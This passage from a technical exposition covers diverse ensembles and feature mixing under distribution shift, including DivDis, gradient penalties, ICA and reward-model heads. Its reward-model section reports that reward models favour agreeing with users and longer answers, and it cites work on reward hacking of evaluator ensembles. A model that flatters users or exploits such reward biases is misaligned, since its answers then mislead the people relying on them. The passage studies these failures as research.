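$$h_0 = \text{maj}(x_1, x_2, x_3), \quad h_1 = \text{maj}(-x_1, x_2, x_3), \quad h_2 = \text{maj}(x_1, -x_2, x_3), \quad h_3 = \text{maj}(x_1, x_2, -x_3).$$

Their outputs on the eight combinations are as follows.

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $h_0$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
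|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | + | + | + |
| + + − | + | − | − | + |
| + − + | + | − | + | − |
| + − − | − | − | + | + |
| − + + | + | + | − | − |
| − + − | − | + | − | + |
| − − + | − | + | + | − |
| − − − | − | − | − | − |

All four heads fit the training data, which contain only the top and bottom rows. The three features agree in those rows, so flipping one vote still leaves a majority of two. Each head also outputs $+1$ on exactly half the target inputs, because reversing all three features reverses its output.

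The heads $h_0$ and $h_1$ differ only in how they count $x_1$, which matters only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ disagree, so the two heads agree on half the inputs. $h_1$ and $h_2$ both output $x_3$ when $x_1 = x_2$ and give opposite outputs otherwise, so they also agree on half. The other pairs work the same way. Two balanced heads that agree on exactly half the inputs are independent, so every pair has zero mutual information. If the heads are confident, all three terms of the DivDis objective are zero.

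None of the four heads equals a single feature. Three match $x_1$ on six of the eight combinations, and $h_1$ matches it on two. A perfect selector therefore returns a head that is right on 75 percent of the target data, although a suitably weighted vote of all four would recover $x_1$.

### Separate features get the same score

Another ensemble has the three features themselves as heads and their product, $x_1x_2x_3$, as the fourth. The product of three equal values of $\pm1$ is that same value, so the product also fits the training labels. All four heads are balanced, and each pair agrees on half the target inputs. This ensemble contains the intended hypothesis and has the same DivDis score as the majority votes.

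Comparing more than two heads at a time would not distinguish the two ensembles. In both, the first three heads produce each of the eight possible output patterns exactly once, and the fourth head is the product of the other three. Reordering the six middle rows of the table turns one ensemble into the other. Any objective computed only from the heads' outputs on the training and target data, including D-BAT's, therefore has the same value for both. An objective can give a better value to the separate features only if it depends on how the heads use their inputs.

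Twenty rules on three features fit the training labels and are balanced on the target data. They form 30 four-head ensembles with a perfect score and no five-head ones. Six of the 30 contain $x_1$, and only one contains all three features. In each of the 24 without $x_1$, the best head matches $x_1$ on exactly 75 percent of the inputs. These counts are direct calculations, not published results, and they assume that every rule is equally likely, which is not the case in training.

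Restricting the heads to linear classifiers makes the problem worse here, because it excludes the product but still allows majority votes. With three linear heads, either the three separate features or any three of the four majority votes can score perfectly. With four linear heads, only the four majority votes can, so no head in an ensemble that reaches the objective's best value follows a single feature.

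### The same ambiguity in independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers separate signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones that each pick up everyone in a room. It usually starts with whitening, which transforms the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening alone does not identify the voices, because any rotation of the whitened signals is also uncorrelated with equal variance.

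The majority votes are a rotation of this kind. Written as sums, they are

$$h_0 = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3), \qquad h_1 = \tfrac12(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3),$$

and similarly for $h_2$ and $h_3$. The coefficients form a rotation matrix in four dimensions, which turns the three features and their product into the four votes. For two balanced heads with outputs of $\pm1$, independence means the same as zero correlation, so the DivDis penalty demands no more than whitening does.

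ICA removes the ambiguity by requiring full independence. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this determines the sources, except for their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Suppose two sources are independent coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, up to scale. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference is always zero when the sum is not, so ICA can rule out this rotation. Two Gaussian sources would remain independent after any rotation, so requiring independence would not identify the right one.

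This solution requires linear mixing. The majority votes are not linear combinations of the three features alone, and $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are as independent of one another as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. ICA with nonlinear mixing faces the same problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, link it to the difficulty of choosing among predictors that fit the same data. They say both problems require extra information, such as data from several environments or data whose distribution changes over time.

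### Why ordinary training mixes features

Ordinary training in the three-feature example finds the plain majority vote, $h_0$. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses moves its weights towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

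In the example, this requires $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 \ge 1$. Putting all the weight on $x_1$ satisfies the constraint with a vector of length 1, while weights of one third each satisfy it with a vector of length 0.58. The equal split is the shortest vector that satisfies it, and on the target data it outputs the majority. Gradient descent that starts from zero keeps the weights equal at every step, because all the training inputs lie on one line and every gradient points along it.

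Features with larger values have more influence on the head's score. If one proxy took the values $\pm2$ instead of $\pm1$, it would contribute four sixths of the score in training and the other two features one sixth each. Its contribution would outweigh the other two combined, so the head's prediction would match that proxy on every target input.

A few training examples in which the proxy is wrong change the solution, but not necessarily the classifier that training returns. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study a task in which the intended feature always equals the label and one proxy equals it with probability $p$. If both features have values $\pm1$ and the data include any exceptions at all, the maximum-margin classifier gives the proxy no weight. Gradient descent approaches this classifier extremely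 slowly. For an exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the weights after training time $t$ are

$$w_{\text{intended}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{proxy}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

With $p = 0.9$, the proxy's weight rises to about 1.1 and stays there, so its influence fades only because the intended feature's weight keeps growing. The proxy has 17 percent as much weight as the intended feature at $t = 1{,}000$ and still has 8 percent at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If $p = 1$, the two weights are always equal. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that the ratio of the proxy's weight to the intended feature's weight falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

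They also describe tasks in which the maximum-margin classifier itself uses the proxy. On images of digits, they found that classifying more examples by the intended features requires a longer weight vector. The vector can then be shorter if the classifier uses the proxy for most examples and the intended features only for the exceptions. Let $R$ be the length of the vector needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed for all the examples. If the proxy has values $\pm1$, its weight is at least $1 - 2\sqrt{R}$. For example, when $R$ is one sixteenth, the proxy's weight is at least 0.5, which is half the required margin.

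*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how irrelevant noise makes this worse. Its inputs have 300 dimensions. One is the label itself, one is a proxy equal to $\pm10$ that has the correct sign in 90 percent of training examples, and the other 298 are random noise. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the proxy had the correct sign in 10 percent of examples. The classifier was right on all the training examples but fewer than 40 percent of the test examples.

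The model had used the proxy for most of the training data and memorised the noise in the exceptions. On new inputs, it was about 90 percent accurate where the proxy was right and about 30 percent accurate where the proxy was wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the proxy than on the intended feature when exceptions are rare enough, the proxy's values are large enough and there are enough noise dimensions. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

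Their remedy is to train for equal margins on all examples instead of large margins. In their task, if there are more examples than dimensions, only a model that relies solely on the intended feature has exactly equal margins. On the CelebA hair-colour task, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 72.8 percent to between 79.4 and 82.8 percent, depending on the loss. But the remedy needs training examples where the proxy disagrees with the label. Without them, splitting the weight equally between the proxy and the intended feature also gives every example the same margin.

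Mixing also has causes other than large margins. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse linear networks trained on clustered data. They prove that a very strong penalty on large outputs leads to the same decision boundary as training with squared error. That boundary still depends most on the features of the largest clusters if the examples within each cluster vary enough.

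In a network with hidden layers, mixing can occur before the output. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) studies two-layer networks on data with $k$ clusters, each with its own feature, where several clusters share a label. It proves that gradient descent from small starting weights makes each hidden neuron respond to a nearly equal average of features. An input change about $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than the most robust network would tolerate can then alter the output. The network learned the features separately when it was trained to name the cluster rather than only the class, but this requires labels that already distinguish the features.

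Experiments also suggest that networks can keep features apart internally. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on data in which a simple proxy agreed with a more complex intended feature in, for example, 90 percent of cases. Some neurons came to respond to the proxy and others to the intended feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the weights on the proxy neurons. An output head on a shared network might therefore be able to isolate the intended feature if the network has learned it. But in all these experiments, the proxy was sometimes wrong. When the proxy is always right, the network can fit the training labels without learning the intended feature.

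### Three input dimensions

In the three-dimensional version of their square task, Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each head's predictions correlated with each input dimension. Independently trained heads relied on all three dimensions about equally, as the equal split of weights would suggest. DivDis heads tended to rely on a single dimension, though some still used more than one.

This result is better than expected from the majority example, possibly because these features vary in strength. Suppose the training data fill two opposite octants of a cube, as they fill two opposite quadrants in the two-dimensional task, with signs chosen so that all three coordinates have the same sign as the label. A linear head then fits every training example only if none of its weights is negative. The rule $-x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, which corresponds to $h_1$, gives the wrong sign on the training input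 $(0.9, 0.2, 0.2)$.

Suppose also that the target inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Two linear heads are then independent only if their weight vectors are perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors with no negative entries cannot both use the same dimension. With three heads, a perfect score therefore requires each head to use exactly one dimension. With two heads, one must use exactly one dimension, but the other may mix the remaining two. Five weight vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another in three dimensions, so no ensemble of five heads has a perfect score.

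In this setting, the training data rule out the mixtures that cause the trouble. They do not do so when yes/no features always change together, or when real-valued features vary in strength only together.

### Reward models that share errors

Reward models for language models show the same kind of mixing on a larger scale. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers, often to guide the training of another model. People tend to prefer better answers, but the answers they prefer can also be longer, sound more confident or agree more with the user, so these features can act as proxies for quality.

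In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. The models' accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds usually scored different answers highest among 16 candidates.

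Ensembles of five gave better results than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. But all the members shared some errors. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that did not address the user's request. Models trained against the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The members disagreed with one another, but none had separated quality from these proxies.

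Newer reward models still have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested four newer models and one older one on questions where each model preferred the correct answer when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, every model favoured agreeing with the user in more than 24 percent of cases. The rate was 63 percent for the older model and 58 percent for one of the newer ones. The paper describes the bias as lying along the same direction in the model's internal activations as the reward signal, which makes it hard to remove with a simple linear correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting for one proxy can increase reliance on another. Penalising length, for example, may increase reliance on flattery or expressed confidence.

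These error rates are for individual models and don't measure how often several models make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some evidence from forecasting. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

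Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite two 2025 studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, that found correlated failures across large families of models. They work out what such correlation does to an average. If $J$ judges have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

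judges with uncorrelated errors. With $\rho = 0.77$, three judges are worth 1.2, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.3.

Disagreement among the judges does not reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. Suppose every judge gives extra points for length. The scores would be exactly the same if the judges had no such bias and longer answers really were better by that amount. The heads' outputs likewise do not distinguish the majority votes from the separate features. Telling shared bias from real quality requires an outside measure of quality, but random error in that measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem.

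Sometimes the labels themselves are the cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward that an unrestricted model would learn from unlimited preference data, and traces systematic bias to people's expressed preferences. If people prefer flattering answers, a model that fits their choices perfectly rewards flattery. An unbiased judge of quality then does not fit the training labels, so a set of heads that all fit them cannot include it, however diverse the heads are.

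### Orthogonal gradients and sparsity

Outputs alone do not distinguish mixed heads from separate ones, so some methods examine each head's input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. Teney and colleagues train several models with a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

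The penalty does not remove the rotation ambiguity in the three-feature example. The weight vectors $(-1, 2, 2)$, $(2, -1, 2)$ and $(2, 2, -1)$ are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero. When the features are $\pm1$, the heads with these weights are the majority votes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$.

A sparsity penalty, which favours heads that use few inputs, can help. A common version sums the absolute values of the weights. If each head has a score of 1 in training, this sum is $5/3$ for each of the three vectors above and 1 for a single feature. But it is also 1 for the equal split $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, so sparsity alone is not enough. Combining the two penalties is enough here, because the sum is smallest only when no weight is negative, and three perpendicular vectors with no negative weights must each use a single feature.

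This calculation assumes that each input value is one feature, which in an image would be one pixel. Teney and colleagues tested several penalties on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture predicted the label. They then tested each picture's predictive rule separately and recorded the accuracy of the best of eight models. Guessing would give 50 percent.

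| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 99.9 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Sparse gradients | 98.5 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Orthogonal gradients | 99.7 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Orthogonal gradients with image constraint | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |

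The penalty on large outputs, one of the losses that Puli and colleagues recommend for equalising margins, made almost no difference here, where the training data contained no exceptions. Sparse gradients did not help either. Orthogonal gradients alone led different models to rely on different single pixels or small groups of pixels, mostly within the digit. Even with 1,024 models, the best accuracies on the other three pictures were only 58 to 67 percent.

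The image constraint was decisive. It penalises a model for responding to changes that do not occur in natural images, such as a change in one isolated pixel. Teney and colleagues learned which changes are natural from unlabelled collages that included all combinations of the four pictures. They then fine-tuned each model on only the pixels it responded to most strongly. Like DivDis, the method therefore needs varied unlabelled data, but it also needs a good model of how natural images vary.

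Lee and colleagues found two further limits when they tested an earlier gradient method by Teney and others without the image constraint. With 16 separate models and small collages, its best accuracies in their implementation were 86 percent on house numbers, 66 percent on clothing and 61 percent on vehicles. Doubling the width and height of the collages reduced all three to between 49 and 52 percent. Accuracy was also close to 50 percent on small collages when the models shared most of their layers. Sharing layers is a problem, according to Teney and colleagues, because a shared network can copy one feature into several internal channels, and the heads can then satisfy the penalty by using different copies.

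## Combining heads when no single head is right

Each of the four heads is a majority vote that mixes all three features, and the best of them match the intended feature $x_1$ on only six of the eight inputs. But a majority vote among $h_0$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the three heads that do not flip $x_1$, matches it on all eight.

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $h_0$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | + | + | + |
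| + + − | + | − | + | + |
| + − + | + | + | − | + |
| + − − | − | + | + | + |
| − + + | + | − | − | − |
| − + − | − | − | + | − |
| − − + | − | + | − | − |
| − − − | − | − | − | − |

On each of the six inputs where the features differ, exactly one of the three heads is wrong, and the other two outvote it.

Dropping a different head gives a different rule. Without $h_2$ the vote equals $x_2$, without $h_3$ it equals $x_3$, and without $h_0$ it equals the product $x_1x_2x_3$. If the designers know that the intended rule is one of these four, they can work out which head to drop from the target labels for $(+,+,-)$ and $(+,-,+)$, because no two of the rules agree on both inputs. They need some labels because a vote among all four heads ties on every input where the features differ.

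The heads also contain $x_1$ in the exact sense of span, since

$$x_1 = \tfrac12(h_0 - h_1 + h_2 + h_3).$$

The four votes are a rotation of the three features and their product, so they have the same span. DivDis cannot distinguish the mixed heads from the separate ones, but this no longer matters if the second stage can fit weights, because both ensembles give the same weighted combinations.

### Spanning with few heads

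The same holds for linear heads. Suppose $d$ heads have perpendicular weight vectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of length 1, and the intended rule has a weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 in the same $d$ dimensions. Then

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^d c_i u_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^d c_i^2 = 1,$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine of the angle between head $i$ and the intended direction. Adding the heads' scores with weights $c_i$ reproduces the intended rule exactly.

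Picking one head does much worse. The squared cosines sum to 1, so at least one cosine has size $1/\sqrt d$ or more, but if the intended direction is an equal mix of all the heads, every cosine has exactly that size. The table shows this worst case for target inputs spread evenly over all directions, assuming the designers reverse the head if its cosine is negative.

| Perpendicular heads | Best cosine | Best single head's accuracy | Best combination's accuracy |
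|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 75 percent | 100 percent |
| 3 | 0.58 | 70 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 0.32 | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| 100 | 0.10 | 53 percent | 100 percent |

With 100 free dimensions, linear combinations of 100 heads can produce every linear rule, but having at least one head within 10 percent of each rule takes around $10^{50}$ heads.

Any $d$ linearly independent heads have the same span, so the heads do not have to be perpendicular. But nearly parallel heads need very large weights, which magnify any small error in either head. If two heads in a plane are one degree apart, reaching the direction perpendicular to the first takes weights of about 57 and −57. More diverse heads make the weights easier to estimate, even when they do not enlarge the span.

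Some methods allow only positive weights. Perpendicular heads can then reach only a fraction $1/2^d$ of all directions, or about 0.1 percent when $d$ is 10. This restriction rules out no solutions in the quarter-turn task, because every line that fits the training data lies between the horizontal and vertical axes and is a weighted average of two heads on those axes. Without averaging, even twenty ideally placed heads leave some of these lines 1.25 percent away from the nearest head.

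### Averaging without labels

Averaging the heads with equal weights requires no labels, and it can help when the heads rely on different proxies. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give an example with dogs, cows and camels. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. For a dog with camel-coloured fur standing on grass, the first model gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The second gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both models misclassify the dog, but their average is correct because it scores dog highest, at 0.4, with cow and camel at 0.3 each.

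They also analyse a three-class task in which each proxy comes loose from the label with probability $p$ and then points to a random class. Two models each use two intended features and three proxies, with no overlap. Up to small noise terms, each model's accuracy is $1 - p^3/9$, and the accuracy of their average is

$$1 - \frac{2p^5}{81} - \frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

At $p = 0.9$ these come to 91.9 and 97.3 percent. The average does better because six proxies are less likely than three to point to the same wrong class.

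In an experiment on digits with 32 coloured patches as proxies, averaging also helped, but the gain shrank as the shift became more severe. With $p = 0.7$, two networks scored 71.1 and 71.8 percent, and their average scored 78.6 percent. With $p = 0.9$, the networks scored 26.0 and 26.6 percent, and their average scored 29.3 percent. When the images had only one proxy, both networks learned it and averaging barely helped. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of proxies that differ between heads but does not eliminate it.

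When models' outputs are averaged, a more confident model has more influence on the result. Lin and colleagues studied CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, and a copy fine-tuned on the ImageNet photographs. Across five shifted test sets, CLIP averaged 58.1 percent accuracy and the fine-tuned copy 53.8 percent. Averaging the networks' internal weights, which is not quite the same as averaging their outputs, gave 63.0 percent. The fine-tuned copy was badly overconfident on the shifted images, and changing the fine-tuning to make it less confident raised the averaged network's accuracy to 64.9 percent.

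The dog example needs at least three classes, because with two classes and positive weights, a combination can be right only on inputs where at least one head is right. No such average can correct an error that every head shares, like the high score that all the reward models gave to a long but irrelevant reply.

### The labels needed to pick one head

The bound on target labels that Lee and colleagues prove for DivDis rests on Hoeffding's inequality. Let $\Delta$ again be the gap in error between the best two heads. A head's error on $m$ random target labels differs from its true error by more than $\Delta/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. The probability that this happens to any of $K$ heads is at most $K$ times as large. If it happens to none of them, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Setting the total probability of failure to $\delta$ gives the bound, $m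 = 2(\ln 2K - \ln\delta)/\Delta^2$. With a gap of 0.2 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the number of labels grows slowly:

| Heads | Labels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 219 |
| 64 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 875 |

The table uses a fixed gap, but the gap shrinks as the heads get closer together. Suppose $K$ heads are evenly spaced over the quarter turn and the intended boundary is the vertical axis. The gap in error between the best two heads is then $1/(2K)$, so the formula gives 140 labels for two heads and about 21,400 for twenty.

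Most of those labels would be needed only to distinguish heads that are almost equally good. If designers will accept any head within 10 percentage points of the best, they can replace $\Delta$ with 0.1, and choosing among twenty heads then takes about 1,340 labels. Real tasks can need far fewer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on digits joined to vehicles, about 32 random labels were enough to identify the better of two heads.

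Exact coverage is impractical because it requires too many heads, not too many labels. With 50 free dimensions, coming within 10 percent of every linear rule takes roughly $10^{25}$ heads, more than anyone can train. By the same formula, about 12,000 labels would be enough to choose among them to within 10 percentage points.

With the majority votes, the heads $h_0$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are equally accurate, so the gap $\Delta$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite number of required labels. It makes no difference which of the three is chosen, since each is wrong on a quarter of the target data.

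### The labels needed to fit weights

*Aggregation for Gaussian regression* (Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp, 2007) compares selecting one predictor with weighting the predictors, given $M$ fixed predictors of a numerical quantity and $n$ noisy labels. The comparison is of the extra squared error that comes from having to learn the selection or the weights from those labels. The table gives the size of this extra error up to constant factors, and the last column evaluates the expressions for 100 predictors and 1,000 labels.

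| Goal | Extra error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best single predictor | $(\ln M)/n$ | 0.005 |
| Match the best weighted average, if $M > \sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1 + M/\sqrt n)/n}$ | 0.04 |
| Match the best combination with any weights | $M/n$ | 0.1 |

By contrast, the error that remains with unlimited labels is lowest for arbitrary weights and highest for a single predictor, because each goal allows every choice that the more restrictive ones allow. Bunea and colleagues conclude that no goal is best in general. But they prove that one procedure, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the number of predictors it uses, comes close to the best possible result for all three, so nobody has to choose a goal beforehand.

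For classifiers, *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* gives the excess error as $\sqrt{(\ln M)/n}$ when nothing is known about label noise. Solving the DivDis bound for $\Delta$ gives the same form. The aggregation paper also states that under the hinge loss, a common training loss for classifiers, finding the best weighted average of heads with outputs between −1 and 1 is the same problem as finding the best single head.

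The hinge loss is 1 minus the output times the correct label, for outputs in that range. Each of $h_0$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ has an average hinge loss of 0.5. Their majority vote lowers the error rate from 25 percent to zero, but their average output also has a loss of 0.5, because it is only one third of the correct label on the six inputs where the features differ. Fitting weights by this loss therefore gives no preference for the vote over a single mixed head.

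### Project and Probe

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns spanning into a practical method. A pretrained image network first converts each picture into a list of numbers, 1,024 in the main experiments. The method then uses the plentiful training labels to find the direction in this space that best predicts the label, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to $d$ directions. Finally, it fits a linear classifier to the $d$ resulting scores using $M$ labelled target examples.

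Let $\Pi_d$ be the projection onto the first $d$ directions and $w_T^*$ the best linear classifier for the target data. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted classifier's loss exceeds the loss of $w_T^*$ by at most a constant times

$$\big\|(I - \Pi_d)\,w_T^*\big\| \;+\; \frac{\sqrt d + B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt M},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss on one example.

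The first term, the bias, is the length of the part of $w_T^*$ that lies outside the span. It is zero when the span contains $w_T^*$. The second term, the variance, measures the error from fitting weights to few labels. Going from one direction to sixteen multiplies $\sqrt d$ by four, so keeping that part of the bound constant requires sixteen times as many labels.

The choice of directions determines how fast the bias falls. With $d$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the bias shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{1 - d/D}$, so using half the dimensions would still leave 71 percent of it. If the target data come from the same distribution as the training data, the first learned direction is enough. The further the target data depart from the training data, the more directions the classifier needs.

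Simulations in 20 dimensions followed this pattern. Without a shift, using one direction gave the best accuracy for every number of target labels, while under the most severe shift, using all 20 was best.

Real images behaved similarly. Waterbirds is a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds, and 95 percent of the training pictures have a matching background. One direction worked best when the target pictures also had matching backgrounds, but the classifier needed more directions and more labels when the backgrounds never matched. The first directions were closer to a background classifier than to a bird classifier, but a small set of directions contained both. When the directions didn't have to be perpendicular, the method often found only the background.

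Chen and colleagues also tested two larger tasks, Living17 and FMoW. Living17 covers 17 kinds of animal, with different breeds or species in the target data. FMoW consists of satellite images of 62 types of land use, with target images from Africa. The table shows percent accuracy with one, two and five target labels per class.

| Method | Living17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 85.7, 92.7, 99.2 | 16.3, 23.6, 33.3 |
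| All 1,024 dimensions | 87.1, 95.0, 98.8 | 17.5, 24.0, 35.1 |
| Project and Probe | 91.2, 95.7, 99.2 | 20.2, 28.7, 37.2 |

On Living17 the advantage almost disappears at five labels per class, as expected if it comes from lower variance. The researchers used more labels than these counts include, because for every method they also chose settings such as $d$ by measuring accuracy on other labelled target examples. The method also depends on the pretrained network. If the network does not represent a feature, that feature is outside the span no matter how many directions the method keeps, and stronger networks gave better results.

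### Reweighting a hundred reward heads

Lee and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in Hypothesis Reweighting. They attached 100 small heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which made it only 0.03 percent larger. All the heads learned from the same general set of human preferences, but each had a fixed random network added to its output, so they fitted the same labels in different ways. The method did not penalize agreement between heads. In early trials, explicit penalties had tended to produce heads that were diverse but inaccurate.

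The loss in the weights $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is usually the number of labelled examples from the new setting that a head gets wrong. One test used two sets of human comparisons, one about which answer is more helpful and the other about which is less harmful. Guessing scores 50 percent.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
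| Reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| Reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |

Reweighting the heads for harmlessness closed about 30 percent of the gap between equal weights and fine-tuning. The remaining gap is only a rough measure of how much of that reading of the preferences the heads fail to cover, because fine-tuning used a whole training set, and the few examples used for reweighting may not be enough to find the best weights.

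Results on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, separate these two causes. Lee and colleagues used the test answers to find the best single head and the best weights, which gives an upper limit for each approach.

| Base model | Equal weights | Reweighted, 10 examples | Best single head | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 87.1 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
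| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 |

The best weights beat the best single head by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, so some combinations of these heads are better than any one of them. But even with the best weights, the two smaller models were wrong on 7 to 10 percent of the comparisons, and reweighting could not fix that with any number of labels.

Lee and colleagues also randomly drew smaller sets from the 100 heads. With 20 labelled examples, average accuracy on ten RewardBench tests rose from 90.9 percent with five heads to 93.0 percent with 25, but only to 93.7 percent with all 100.

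The weighting rule scores each head separately, so it can miss a good combination. If the majority votes output only $+1$ or $-1$, a head with one fewer error than another gets $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight. If one of $h_0$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ has fewer errors than each of the other two, it therefore outweighs them together, and the ensemble copies that mixed head, with its 25 percent error rate. With ten random labels on inputs where the features differ, this happens 72 percent of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of labels grows.

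Reward heads are less extreme than this example. Lee and colleagues tried dividing the loss by several constants, which changes how even the weights are. With 20 examples, almost always selecting a single head gave 92.9 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for the standard rule.

The method did much less for other kinds of shift. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task with images from a new hospital, it raised accuracy from 71.5 to 75.2 percent. It beat fine-tuning with four or eight labelled examples, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew. On four other datasets of text, satellite images and wildlife images, reweighting changed the score by at most 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads may not cover the behaviour these tasks need, in which case reweighting cannot produce it.

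The comparison figures suggest that poor features were not always the problem. On FMoW, the ensemble scored 32.8 percent in the worst region with or without reweighting, while retraining only a network's last layer on labelled, group-balanced data scored 42.8 percent. On CivilComments, a task of detecting toxic comments, the ensemble scored 58.1 percent on the worst group and last-layer retraining scored 72.5 percent. The methods used different networks and labels, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if a shared network had learned useful features that its heads did not span.

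## What happened in experiments when heads were added

Extra heads helped on an artificial task with four known features but made almost no difference in the main tests on photographs. In most of these experiments, researchers trained ensembles of several sizes and used the test labels to find the best head in each. No practical selector can do better, so a low score means the ensemble contained no good head.

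Scoring an ensemble by its best head slightly favours large ensembles, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight even when the heads differ only by chance. A small rise in score with ensemble size is therefore weak evidence that extra heads help. If the score stays flat despite this bias, that is fairly strong evidence that they don't.

### Four features in one picture

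The clearest gains came on the four-picture collages. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) introduced this task in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They trained small separate networks in parallel, using the earlier form of the gradient penalty, which had no image constraint. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, they also trained the same kind of network on collages in which only one picture predicted the label.

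Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on these collages in 2022, using target collages in which the four pictures varied independently. The table shows the best head's accuracy on each picture's rule, where guessing would score 50%.

| Ensemble | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
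| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 networks | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
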